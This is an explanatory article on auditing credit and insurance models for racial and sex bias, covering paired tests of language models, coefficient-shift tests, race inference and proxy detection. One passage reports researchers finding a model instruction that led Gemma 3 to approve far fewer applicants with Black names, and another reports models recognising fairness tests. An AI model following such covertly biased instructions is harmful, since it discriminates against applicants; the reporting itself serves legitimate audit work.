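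Cook and Kazinnik tested five models with downloadable parameters, all available in July 2024, on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They stated the applicant's race in one experiment. In another, they gave the applicant's university instead, either Howard or Brigham Young University. The table shows the average extra interest for the Black applicant or Howard graduate, and the share of applicants whose rate changed at all:

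| Model | Race stated: gap (basis points) | Race stated: rates that changed | University: gap (basis points) | University: rates that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17% | 16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23% | 1 | 11% |
| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 | 26% |

With Command R, changing the university altered more of the rates than changing the stated race did, although the average gap was smaller. Almost all students at Brigham Young are members of the Mormon church, so the university swap changes the applicant's likely religion as well as race.

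The results depended heavily on the rest of the request. When Command R received only a credit score and the applicant's race, it set interest rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white ones. With the full set of financial details, it set them 23 basis points higher. In a short request to Mistral, the rates for Black applicants were 31 basis points higher when the instructions described the loan officer as white, and 37 basis points lower when they described the officer as Black. A paired test therefore measures the effect of a detail in one setting, and a lender should test with the exact instructions it plans to use with customers.

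*MASCA* (2025) describes a credit assessor made up of several language models. Switching the applicant's gender from male to female changed 14 of 115 outcomes and lowered the accuracy from 65.2% to 58.3%. Removing gender altogether lowered the accuracy further, to 51.3%, so the first drop may reflect sensitivity to any change in the input rather than bias against women. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to know how much the results vary when nothing relevant changes.

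### Newer audits with names

The gap between white and Black names in Tripathy and Buckmann's audit was 0.13 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.7. That interval excludes the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found with names. The model's confidence in its decisions was also nearly the same for both groups, and results were similarly even for two other models.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba, using 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they gave 12 base applications 40 different names and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes/no decision. They also had the models rank applications in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In lending,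 Black applicants got ratings 0.045 points higher than white ones, but the difference was not significant after that correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could find gaps by planting some in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. In lending, the smallest ranking gap it had a good chance of detecting was 0.13 positions. The audit is therefore good evidence against large gaps in these models, but weaker evidence against small ones.

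Some of its other results show problems that can arise in a paired test. When the four applications in a ranking were identical except for the names, the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked what the request was for, they described 89% of these rankings as tests of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the quality across races, so they could still measure the effect of race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any racial difference they found.

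In a side experiment on hiring, applications with Black names were rated 0.32 points lower, but those applications were weaker to begin with. When the same applications were compared, the difference between names was 0.01 points.

We can't conclude that newer models have solved the problem, because the audits differ in more than the age of the models. The largest gaps appeared when researchers stated the applicant's race, while the newest audits used only names, which had much smaller effects even in 2024. Neither of the 2026 audits measured interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues found the most consistent gaps.

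### Whether instructions to avoid bias help

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias removed the approval gap and about 60% of the interest rate gap. Reminding it of the law removed about 70% of the approval gap and about 30% of the interest rate gap. Both instructions are easy to add. However, a lender that tested only approvals would wrongly conclude that the first one had solved the problem.

Cook and Kazinnik, however, argue that bias is embedded deep in the models they studied, and that an instruction may mask it without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal calculations, which reduced the racial gap by 33% on average and by up to 70%. The simple instruction did at least as well with GPT-4 Turbo, though the models and tasks were different.

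A model's instructions can also create a racial gap in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instruction was to treat the applicant's name and region as signs of "social credibility". Given that instruction, Gemma 3 approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names on 500 new pairs. A lender would therefore need to repeat the paired test whenever it changes the model's instructions.

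### Race that the model never receives

Most credit-scoring models have no field for race or name, so changing the applicant's race on paper cannot change the score. An unchanged score is therefore not evidence that the model avoids proxies for race. In the invented town, a model that uses only postcode would predict a default rate of 4.8% in the north and 7.2% in the south. Switching an applicant from group A to group B would not change the prediction. But most of group B lives in the south, so the average prediction would be 6.7% for group B and 5.3% for group A. The tester has to change the postcode to see any effect.

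Even then, as with shuffling one feature at a time, the test can understate the effect of location, because the nearest branch and telephone code stay the same. The Upstart test likewise measured the effect of the college alone, but real graduates of Howard and NYU may also differ in income, occupation and where they live. Measuring the total difference between them requires data on real applicants, so Girouard's complaint is partly justified here.

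Carelessly changing details can produce impossible applicants, as shuffling can, such as a 22-year-old with a 25-year credit history. Simulated applicants can be unrealistic too, and Cook and Kazinnik discarded 3 of their original 200 for reasons such as an age over 100. Using a single realistic applicant avoids this problem but limits what the tester can conclude, because the applicant's college, for example, might matter a lot for a 24-year-old with a short credit history and hardly at all for a 45-year-old with a long one.

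A price gap shows that the model uses a feature, but not that the use is unjustified. For example, raising an applicant's utilisation from 30% to 85% should raise the price, because people with high utilisation default more often. An applicant's college might predict repayment within each racial group, or it might be a proxy for race, and Upstart's quotes could look the same in both cases. The tester needs to know borrowers' race and whether they repaid to tell these cases apart, and made-up applications don't provide that information.

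## Testing whether a feature stands in for a protected characteristic

A tester who has records of real borrowers' features, repayment and race can regress default on the features, then add race and check whether the coefficients change. If the coefficient on postcode falls to zero, postcode was predicting default only through its link with race.

### The coefficient-shift test

Let D be 1 for borrowers who default and 0 for the rest, let W be the feature, and let A be 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. With the characteristic included, a linear regression has the form

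D = a + bW + cA + error.

The effect of the characteristic, c, is the difference in default rates between the groups among borrowers with the same value of W. It need not be causal. Another regression describes how group membership varies with the feature:

A = d + sW + error.

Substituting this expression for A in the first equation gives

D = (a + cd) + (b + cs)W + error.

A lender who leaves out the characteristic therefore gets a coefficient of b + c × s on the feature instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term, c × s, omitted-variable bias. This formula is exact in any sample when the tester uses ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. It also holds when the model includes other features, as long as the regression for A includes them too.

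Suppose W is a yes/no flag. Members of the group default 10 percentage points more often than other people with the same flag value, so c is 0.10. The group's share is 50 percentage points higher among people with the flag than among people without it, so s is 0.5 and the extra term is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

| Feature | Coefficient without the characteristic | Coefficient with the characteristic |
|---|---|---|
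| Pure proxy | 0.05 | 0 |
| Partial proxy | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The pure proxy's coefficient falls to zero. The partial proxy's coefficient falls by a fifth to 0.20, which is its predictive effect among people in the same group.

The invented town gives the same result. On either side of town, members of group B default 4 percentage points more often than members of group A. Group B's share is 80% in the south and 20% in the north, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.6 gives 0.024, which equals the gap between the southern default rate of 7.2% and the northern rate of 4.8%. Adding race reduces the coefficient on postcode to zero. In the town's other portfolio, utilisation is also correlated with race, but the two groups default at the same rate at any given level of utilisation. Since c is therefore zero, adding race leaves the coefficient on utilisation at 0.09.

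Several features can together act as a proxy. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank whose model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, each contributing half of the predictive power. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both contributions fall to zero. With dozens of such features, each coefficient might change too little for anyone to notice.

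The coefficient can also grow when the tester adds the characteristic, because c and s can have opposite signs. In that case the lender gave the feature too little weight.

A shift does not show why the groups differ. If members of one group have less savings and the lender has no data on savings, c will include the effect of savings. Adding savings to the regression might then remove most of the shift. The result depends on which other variables the tester includes, so it is best to choose them before looking at the data.

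Logistic regression follows the rule only approximately. Suppose a flag and a characteristic are unrelated, each applies to half of borrowers, and each adds 1 to z, starting from −3. Leaving the characteristic out of the regression lowers the flag's coefficient from 1 to 0.97, even though the flag is not a proxy. The distortion is larger when the characteristic has a stronger effect. A tester can avoid it by using a linear regression or by comparing predicted probabilities instead of coefficients.

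### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

US law generally bars lenders from recording race on applications other than those for mortgages, so the data for this test rarely exist. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) obtained such data by linking the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. The credit bureau TransUnion supplied the records as of June 2003 and December 2004, so the researchers could see who had fallen behind on payments.

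They built their own scoring model, using 19 of the 312 features that TransUnion provided. It had separate scorecards for people with short credit files, people with clean records and people with serious past problems. The researchers then kept the features fixed and estimated their weights again in two ways:

- They used only one group, either non-Hispanic white people or people aged 40 and over. With a single racial group in the data, no feature can gain weight by standing in for race. The drawback is a smaller sample, and weights that may not suit everyone else.
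- They used the whole sample and added race or age to the regression, as in the coefficient-shift test. They used these variables only to estimate the other weights and left them out when calculating scores. This assumes that belonging to a group moves everyone's risk by the same amount.

Removing the influence of race changed almost nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score of Black people rose by 0.1 points with either method, and only about 2% of all individuals saw their scores change by 5 points or more. The models also ranked borrowers about equally well. The researchers then added the unused features one at a time to check whether a link with race had hidden a useful one, and found none.

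In the original model, Black people scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white people, and nearly all of this gap remained. The test concerns the weights on the features, so it may find no proxy even when groups' average scores are far apart. Black borrowers also fell behind more often than other people with the same scores, which suggests that c was not zero. The shifts were small because none of the 19 features had a correlation above 0.1 with any racial group.

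This is strong evidence about scores based only on credit history, but it is little help in judging a model that uses an applicant's college, postcode or bank transactions. The Federal Reserve did not test those features, and they may be more closely linked to race.

The result for age was different. When the researchers removed its influence, the average score rose by 1.5 points for people aged 62 or over and fell by 0.4 for people under 30. Most of the change came from the average age of a person's accounts, which is closely correlated with the person's age. The weights on this feature covered a wider range in the age-neutral model, so adding age made the feature's coefficient grow. The formula would produce this pattern if older people repaid slightly less reliably than younger people with similar credit files.

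Correcting the weight and dropping the feature have opposite effects on young people's scores. Without the average age of accounts, people under 30 with clean records would have scored 5.4 points higher, because they would no longer lose points for their short histories. But dropping the feature would also discard information about risk among people of the same age. The Federal Reserve therefore preferred the age-neutral weights, which separated good and bad borrowers as well as the original weights. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor developed a general version of this remedy in 2011.

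The age-neutral weights did harm one group, recent immigrants. Their short US credit histories make their files look like those of young people, but they repay better than their scores predict. These weights lowered their average score by another 0.7 points.

The researchers found little sign that any feature was a proxy for sex, though they did not publish the detailed results. Many features describing department-store accounts had correlations above 0.2 with sex but hardly predicted repayment.

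### The FTC's study of insurance scores

Car insurers in the US use credit histories to predict claims. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a companion study by the Federal Trade Commission, tested whether these scores stand in for race. The outcome was the amount that insurers actually paid on claims. The researchers predicted it with and without the credit-based score, and repeated the comparison after adding race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. This table shows how much the score raised each group's average predicted risk:

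| Group | Without the added variables | With the added variables | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 10% | 8.9% | 1.1 points |
| Hispanics | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.7 points |

The FTC attributes the difference to the score acting as a proxy. The difference accounts for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. Some of it may reflect neighbourhood income instead of race, since the researchers added both at once. The rest of the increase remains because people with low scores also had higher predicted claims within each group, and African Americans and Hispanics were more likely to have low scores.

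Other variables, such as how long a person had been with the same insurer, had a proxy effect similar in size to that of credit data, relative to how much each influenced predicted risk.

The source of the report's data is one weakness. Five insurers with 27% of the market provided the data, according to insideARM, a news site for the debt-collection industry. Pamela Jones Harbour, the only one of the five commissioners to vote against the report, wrote that she distrusted the integrity of the dataset.

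### Colorado's draft test for insurers

Colorado tried to make the coefficient-shift test a legal requirement. The Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft rule for life insurers on September 27, 2023, under a 2021 state law against unfair discrimination, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The rule, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, has separate sections on estimating race and on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables.

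In the tests that *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes, the insurer first regresses its approvals or premiums on race, and may include a limited set of approved control variables. The insurer fails the test if the racial gap is statistically significant and larger than 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.

To test individual variables, the insurer fits two more regressions. One includes traditional underwriting factors, non-traditional variables and race, and the other leaves out race. If the coefficient on a non-traditional variable differs between them, the draft treats this as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. The draft sets no minimum size for the difference, so even a trivial one would count.

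Colorado had not yet adopted the testing rules when its Division of Insurance issued *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, which answered insurers' questions about the reports due in December 2024. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that life, car and health insurers do not have to describe such testing in their annual reports until the state adopts the rules.

### Testing actual outcomes or the model's own output

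The Federal Reserve and the FTC used what borrowers and drivers did as the outcome in their regressions, while Colorado's draft uses the insurer's decisions. The two regressions look almost identical, but Colorado's can miss a pure proxy completely.

Suppose a score is exactly 2W + 3X. A regression of the score on W and X recovers the coefficients 2 and 3 with no error. Adding race cannot improve a perfect fit, so race gets a coefficient of zero and the coefficients on W and X do not change. The same is true of any linear score when the regression includes all its inputs, regardless of how those inputs relate to race.

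For a model of the invented town that uses only postcode, the two versions of the test give opposite results:

| Outcome in the regression | Coefficient on southern postcode, without race | Coefficient on southern postcode, with race |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default | 0.024 | 0 |
| The model's prediction | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The regression on predictions correctly shows that the model adds 2.4 points for a southern postcode. It does not include the repayment data needed to tell whether the lender had a good reason for adding them.

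In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) examined the VantageScore credit scores of about 498,000 people in North Carolina. They had no access to the formula, so they regressed the scores on 13 measures that approximate its published inputs. These measures explained 75% of the variation in scores. When they added the racial make-up of each person's zip code, the coefficients barely changed. The coefficient on the share of accounts always paid on time, for example, fell from 227.8 to 225.4.

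Sandy and colleagues also estimated the weights using only zip codes where at least 97% of mortgage applicants were white. In the zip codes with the most Black applicants, the average predicted score was 658.7 with these weights and 658.9 with the original ones. Sandy and colleagues conclude that the credit features are unlikely to be proxies for race. However, the score applies the same formula to everyone, so its weights should be much the same in any group, even if one input is a pure proxy. The Federal Reserve's similar experiment was informative because its outcome was repayment rather than a score.

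In their regression, the score was still related to race after controlling for the 13 measures. A person in a zip code that is 45% Black scored about 9 points lower than someone with the same measures in a zip code that is 3.5% Black. The published inputs include neither race nor zip code, so the gap probably arises because the 13 measures miss some of the information in the credit files.

An auditor who leaves some of the model's inputs out of a regression of its output can also blame the wrong feature. Suppose an auditor of the invented town's lender knows each applicant's utilisation and race but not their postcode. The model uses only postcode, and its average prediction is 1.44 points higher for group B. Utilisation is unrelated to postcode within each group, but applicants with high utilisation still get predictions 0.30 points higher on average because more of them belong to group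 B. When the auditor adds race to the regression, the coefficient on utilisation falls from 0.30 points to zero, as it would for a pure proxy, even though the model does not use utilisation.

A regression on prices can still show whether people with the same approved risk factors pay different amounts, which is the purpose of the first part of Colorado's test. Determining whether a feature is a proxy requires looking at the outcomes that the prices are supposed to predict.

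### Why the usual margins of error fail for prices

Whichever outcome the tester uses, a small shift could be due to the particular sample. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. Huang and Hooker show that the usual ways of calculating it give wrong results when an algorithm sets prices.

Most pricing algorithms always give the same price for the same application. Their prices deviate from the regression line because the algorithm's price bands, territories and curves do not lie on a straight line, and the deviations may be systematically larger in some neighbourhoods than in others. The standard formula for the standard error treats these deviations as random noise with the same spread everywhere. Huang and Hooker instead use a sandwich estimator, which takes account of the size of the deviation at each observation. For the racial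 price gaps of 34 insurers, this changed the standard error by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.78. The standard formula gave too large an error for some insurers and too small an error for others, so there is no simple way to err on the side of caution.

The coefficient shift has a further problem, because it is the difference between two estimates. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is

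variance of the shift = variance of the first coefficient + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two coefficients rise and fall together from sample to sample. Both regressions use the same prices, so an unusual sample moves both coefficients similarly and their difference stays fairly stable. Treating the coefficients as independent omits the covariance and makes the standard error of the difference much too large. For one insurer, Metropolitan Property & Casualty, the standard error was 0.0245 without the covariance and 0.0021 with it. If the two coefficients are equally variable, these figures imply that their correlation is about 0.99.

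Huang and Hooker describe the independence assumption as standard practice and trace it to the Hausman test, a 1978 method for comparing two regressions. But the Hausman test subtracts one variance from the other instead of adding them. A lender testing actual defaults rather than fixed prices also needs to include the covariance, because two regressions on the same set of defaults share their data.

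### The results for 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker applied their method to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of the residents were not white. The average premium was $482 in these areas and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%, while the average cost of claims was only 11.6% higher.

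They first tested for a price gap between areas with similar claim costs, also controlling for whether the zip code was in Chicago. They used equivalence testing, in which an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a set tolerance, because an ordinary significance test can miss a large gap when the sample is small. The tolerance was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and there was also a limit on the ratio of the two prices. All 34 insurers failed, with estimated gaps of $34 to $158 a year.

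They then tested whether the area's claim costs acted as a proxy for its racial make-up. They flagged an insurer if the coefficient on claim costs changed by more than 10% and the change was statistically significant.

| Standard error | Insurers with a significant shift | Insurers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the coefficients as independent | 0 | 0 |
| Including the covariance | 34 | 16 |

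For Metropolitan Property & Casualty, the coefficient shifted by 12.5%. This shift was 1.3 standard errors with the uncorrected formula and 15.7 with the corrected one. Shifts for the 16 flagged insurers ranged from 10.2% to 22.2%.

The change from 0 to 34 shows how badly the uncorrected formula performs, but it shows little about the insurers that the first test didn't. Each insurer's coefficient shifts by its racial price gap multiplied by the slope of racial make-up on claim costs. That slope, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.09, and it is about the same for every insurer because the zip codes are the same. Since every insurer had a clear price gap, every coefficient had to shift.

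Whether an insurer was flagged therefore depended on the 10% threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as their own judgement. The percentage shift depends on how strongly the insurer's prices follow claim costs. USAA Casualty was flagged with a shift of 11.5%, although its price gap of $35 was one of the smallest. Metropolitan Group had a gap of $120 but was not flagged, because its shift was 9.3%. Its prices respond much more strongly to claim costs, so a larger absolute shift was a smaller percentage of its coefficient.

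Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not a judgment of any insurer. They had zip-code averages instead of data on individuals, and they took racial make-up from the census. The claim costs for each zip code combined all insurers' losses from 2012 to 2014, so they did not reflect any one insurer's experience, and the quotes were from 2017. Their regressions explained only 44% of the variation in prices on average, so unobserved but legitimate pricing factors may account for part of the gaps. The same missing factors make it hard to conclude that claim costs were a proxy, because the regressions modelled insurers' prices, not actual claims.

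### Inferring race from surname and address

Most lenders cannot run even the better version of the test directly, because they have no record of borrowers' race. The common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. For each group, it multiplies two numbers:

- the share of people with that surname who belong to the group
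- the share of the group's whole population that lives in that area

Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probabilities. Suppose a person has a surname whose holders are 40% Black and 60% white, and lives in a zip code that is home to 0.3% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents. The products are 0.40 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for Black and 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for white. The probability that the person is Black is 0.0012/0.0018, or 67%, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

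A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name. Colorado's draft would require insurers to use BIFSG, as the American Academy of Actuaries noted in its comments. Both methods assume that once a person's race is known, their name gives no further information about where they live. This is not quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

Many testers then place each person in the most likely group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the resulting errors with North Carolina's voter records, which include voters' self-reported race. They applied BIFSG to 1.85 million voters in 100 zip codes. Of the people it labelled as Black, 74% had reported being Black. It correctly labelled only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters and labelled 32% of them as white.

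### How errors in race affect the results

Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex. The average was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Wrong race labels mix the groups, which by itself should shrink the apparent gap. Based on the true group averages, people labelled as Black should pay only $2.08 more than voters who are actually white, because some of them are white themselves. People labelled as white should pay $0.37 more than voters who are actually white, because some of them are not. The apparent gap would then be $1.71.

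When Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the real premiums, however, the gap was larger with inferred race than with reported race:

| Other variables in the regression | Monthly gap, reported race | Monthly gap, inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The likely reason is that the errors depend on where people live. The method tends to label Black residents of mostly white areas as white, and white residents of mostly Black areas as Black. The labels therefore correspond to neighbourhood more closely than actual race does, and insurance premiums also depend on neighbourhood. The distortion may be unusually large in this study, because everyone of the same age and sex in a zip code had the same premium. A credit score that does not use location would probably be less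 affected.

Xin and colleagues studied the coefficient on race itself, but the same errors can bias the coefficient-shift test in either direction. If the labels are wrong at random, adding them to the regression removes only part of a proxy's coefficient. For example, if 10% of people in the invented town have the wrong label, the coefficient on postcode falls from 2.4 points to 1.1 instead of to zero, so a pure proxy appears to have predictive power of its own.

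Errors in race labels that follow neighbourhood lines can have the opposite effect and make a sound feature look like a proxy. Suppose default rates differ between parts of the same postcode because a factory has closed in one of them, and race plays no role. Labels inferred from more exact addresses will partly reflect this difference, and adding them to the regression can reduce the coefficient on postcode. In the extreme case, the method labels everyone in the south as group B and everyone in the north as group A. The race label and postcode are then the same variable, and no regression can separate them. The test is therefore least reliable for features based on location, which are among the most likely proxies for race.

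US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race, so a lender that also offers mortgages can check how much errors in inferred race affect the test. It can run the test on its mortgage loans twice, once with recorded race and once with inferred race, and compare the shifts. Testing for age is simpler because credit bureaus hold people's dates of birth.

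## Proxies made of several features, and what happens when one is removed

The coefficient-shift test usually examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a proxy that appears only when a model combines features. Suppose a lender knows whether each applicant rents and whether they have a store card. Half of each racial group rents, and half of each group has a store card. But everyone in group B has exactly one of these two flags, and everyone in group A has both or neither:

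| | No store card | Store card |
|---|---|---|
| Owns home | Group A | Group B |
| Rents | Group B | Group A |

Neither flag alone gives any information about race, but the two together identify it perfectly. As in the invented town, suppose 4% of group A and 8% of group B default, and that the flags are otherwise unrelated to default. A linear regression of default on the two flags gives both a coefficient of zero, and adding race to the regression doesn't change either coefficient. A decision tree can split on one flag and then the other, and so predict 4% for group A and 8% for group B. Its AUC is then 0.589, the same as if it had used race itself.

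Shuffling a feature within racial groups exposes a pure proxy like postcode, but it also fails here. If the tester shuffles only the renting flag, the AUC falls to 0.5, as it would for a sound feature. The AUC stays at 0.589 only if the tester shuffles the two flags together, which requires knowing that they form a proxy jointly.

In real data, it is more common for several features to each carry some information about race, and adding them up cancels their separate errors. Suppose each of *n* features has a correlation of 0.6 with race, and the features are related to each other only through race. If a model gives them equal weight, the squared correlation between their sum and race is 0.36*n*/(1 + 0.36(*n* − 1)). This is 0.36 for one feature, 0.53 for two, 0.74 for five and 0.85 for ten.

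### The reconstruction test

A tester can check for joint proxies by trying to reconstruct the protected characteristic:

1. Take the features that the lender's model uses, and add each borrower's race.
2. Train a second model to predict race from those features.
3. Measure its AUC on borrowers it has not seen.

An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the features contain little information about race, but only if the second model is at least as flexible as the lender's. With the two flags above, a logistic regression would have an AUC of 0.5 and a decision tree would have an AUC of 1.

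A high AUC shows that the lender's model could infer race, but not that it does. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) give the example of a bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones, and approves applicants from one of each. An applicant's zip code predicts their race, but the bank's rule is unrelated to race. They point out that almost any protected characteristic becomes predictable with enough features, so banning features that predict one would rule out most machine-learning models.

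The test is also unreliable when the tester has inferred race from surname and address. A model that includes postcode will predict the inferred labels well partly because those labels came from the address.

### Finding the part of a model that acts as a proxy

Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the model. They say a model has proxy use of a characteristic if some part of its calculation is closely associated with the characteristic and also influences the output. A part can be, for example, one branch of a decision tree or the sum of several terms in a formula.

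They measure association between a part's output, X, and the characteristic, Z, as

1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Even a fairly close match can score low on this scale. In the invented town, postcode matches race for 80% of people, but the association is only 0.16.

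The part and the characteristic must each predict the other, because the part may contain much more information than the characteristic. If only the last digit of a zip code indicates race, the whole zip code is not a perfect proxy, because race does not predict the other digits, but a model that picks out the last digit has a perfect proxy.

A part's influence is the probability that the decision changes when the tester replaces the part's output with its output for another randomly chosen person. The tester sets a minimum for each measure and searches the model for parts that exceed both minimums.

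Measuring the association and influence of parts of a model can reveal proxies that a comparison of approval rates would miss. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. Suppose it approves only keen applicants from white areas and only uninterested applicants from Black areas, and half of each group is keen. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, but the bank rejects the Black applicants who want loans. If the areas match race perfectly and are equally large, the part of the model that checks the area has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision.

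In one of their experiments, a bank lends to people if a decision tree predicts that they earn more than $50,000. They trained the tree on census data that omitted sex, but its first split used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair program replaces parts of a model with constants, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. It kept the split on relationship status and replaced a later test of education, which made the relationship split less influential. They acknowledge that it would be better to remove the information about sex from the relationship feature.

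They also trained a tree on 125 Japanese credit applications, again without sex. The association with sex was 0.005 for the whole tree and 0.020 for its first split, which tested whether the applicant was jobless. They have a person judge whether each proxy is acceptable, because a lender could have a good reason to ask about jobs. That judgement is essential, because their definition of a proxy doesn't depend on whether that part of the model predicts default within groups. In the invented town, for example, utilisation is a sound feature, but its association with race is 0.016, nearly as high as the 0.020 between joblessness and sex.

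The method needs the model's code and a record of the protected characteristic. It can also miss a proxy spread over many parts that each have little influence.

### The version for linear models

For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search all combinations of features at once. If the model is β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is any sum

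P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

in which each α is between 0 and 1. A component can therefore include all of one feature's contribution, half of another's and none of a third's. Its association is its squared correlation with the protected characteristic. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

The search looks for the most influential component whose association is above a chosen minimum. An approximate version took less than a second on the data tested. It never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence, so the tester has to recalculate the influence of each component it finds.

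One test of the method used a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 features, none of which directly measured race. The feature most closely related to race had an association of 0.73 with it. A component made from 58 features had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Someone checking the features one at a time would have underestimated how closely part of the model tracked race.

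However, a component's influence can greatly overstate its effect on the final predictions. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, but other features cancelled out most of this variation.

The tester can exempt one feature that has a good justification. A lender might exempt past late payments, for example. A component is then acceptable if removing that feature stops it from being a proxy, and if it isn't much more closely associated with the characteristic than the feature alone is. But exempting any one feature made little difference in the crime model, because so many others carried the same information.

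### Better modelling or inferring race

A more flexible model could widen racial gaps by inferring race from combinations of features, which economists call triangulation. It could also widen them by finding real patterns of risk that are more common in some groups. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using data on US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal* (2022).

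An earlier version of the work, described on the economics website VoxEU, used data on about 10 million mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. The researchers predicted default with a logistic regression and with a random forest, and gave neither model the borrower's race. The forest predicted a lower risk of default than the regression did for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

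They then moved from the regression to the forest in two steps, first adding race to the regression and then switching to a forest that also had race. If the forest's advantage came mostly from inferring race, the first step should produce most of the improvement. That step produced less than 10% of the total improvement on each of three measures of accuracy. But with the renting and store-card flags, adding race to the regression would produce all of the improvement, since the AUC would rise from 0.5 to 0.589 and the forest would add nothing.

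This is good evidence that triangulation was not the main source of the forest's accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the racial gap, because a small gain in overall accuracy can still come with large changes for a minority of borrowers. The regression also gave race a single coefficient, so if race affects risk differently at different incomes, the decomposition attributes that pattern to flexibility.

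Fuster and colleagues also estimated how lenders would use the predictions. Switching to the forest would make interest rates more unequal among approved borrowers, but it would help disadvantaged groups get approved.

### Finding the features behind a gap in approvals

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) start from a gap between groups and look for the features that produce it. They first test whether approval is statistically independent of sex. They repeat the test within classes of similar applicants, and among applicants who repaid.

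If the gap is significant, they give every applicant the same value of one feature, such as loan duration, and rerun the finished model. They repeat this for every possible value of the feature. If the gap stops being significant at any value, they call the feature a candidate, meaning it may be one of the causes. Fixing one feature can be enough to break up a joint proxy.

The German Credit data used in the tests covers 310 women and 690 men. Most models trained without sex as a feature passed, but a neural network failed, with a p-value of about 0.01 in the test for equal approval rates. A decision tree passed with one range of settings and failed with another. People usually choose such settings with only accuracy in mind.

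The failing tree had six candidate features: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone was only weakly related to sex and default, so it would not have stood out in a list of correlations.

Being a candidate is weak evidence that a feature is a proxy. The tree's p-value was 0.022, so a modest change in the decisions could push it above 0.05. At one value of account status, the tree approved everyone, which makes the approval rates trivially equal. The sample was also so small that, if 70% of applicants are approved, the gap between women and men has to exceed about six percentage points to be significant. Passing the test therefore does not mean that the gap is gone.

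### Dropping a feature

Removing a suspect feature and retraining the model works for the renting and store-card flags, because neither works as a proxy without the other. It does little when many features carry the same information. In the example of ten features with a combined association of 0.85, dropping one lowers the association only to 0.84.

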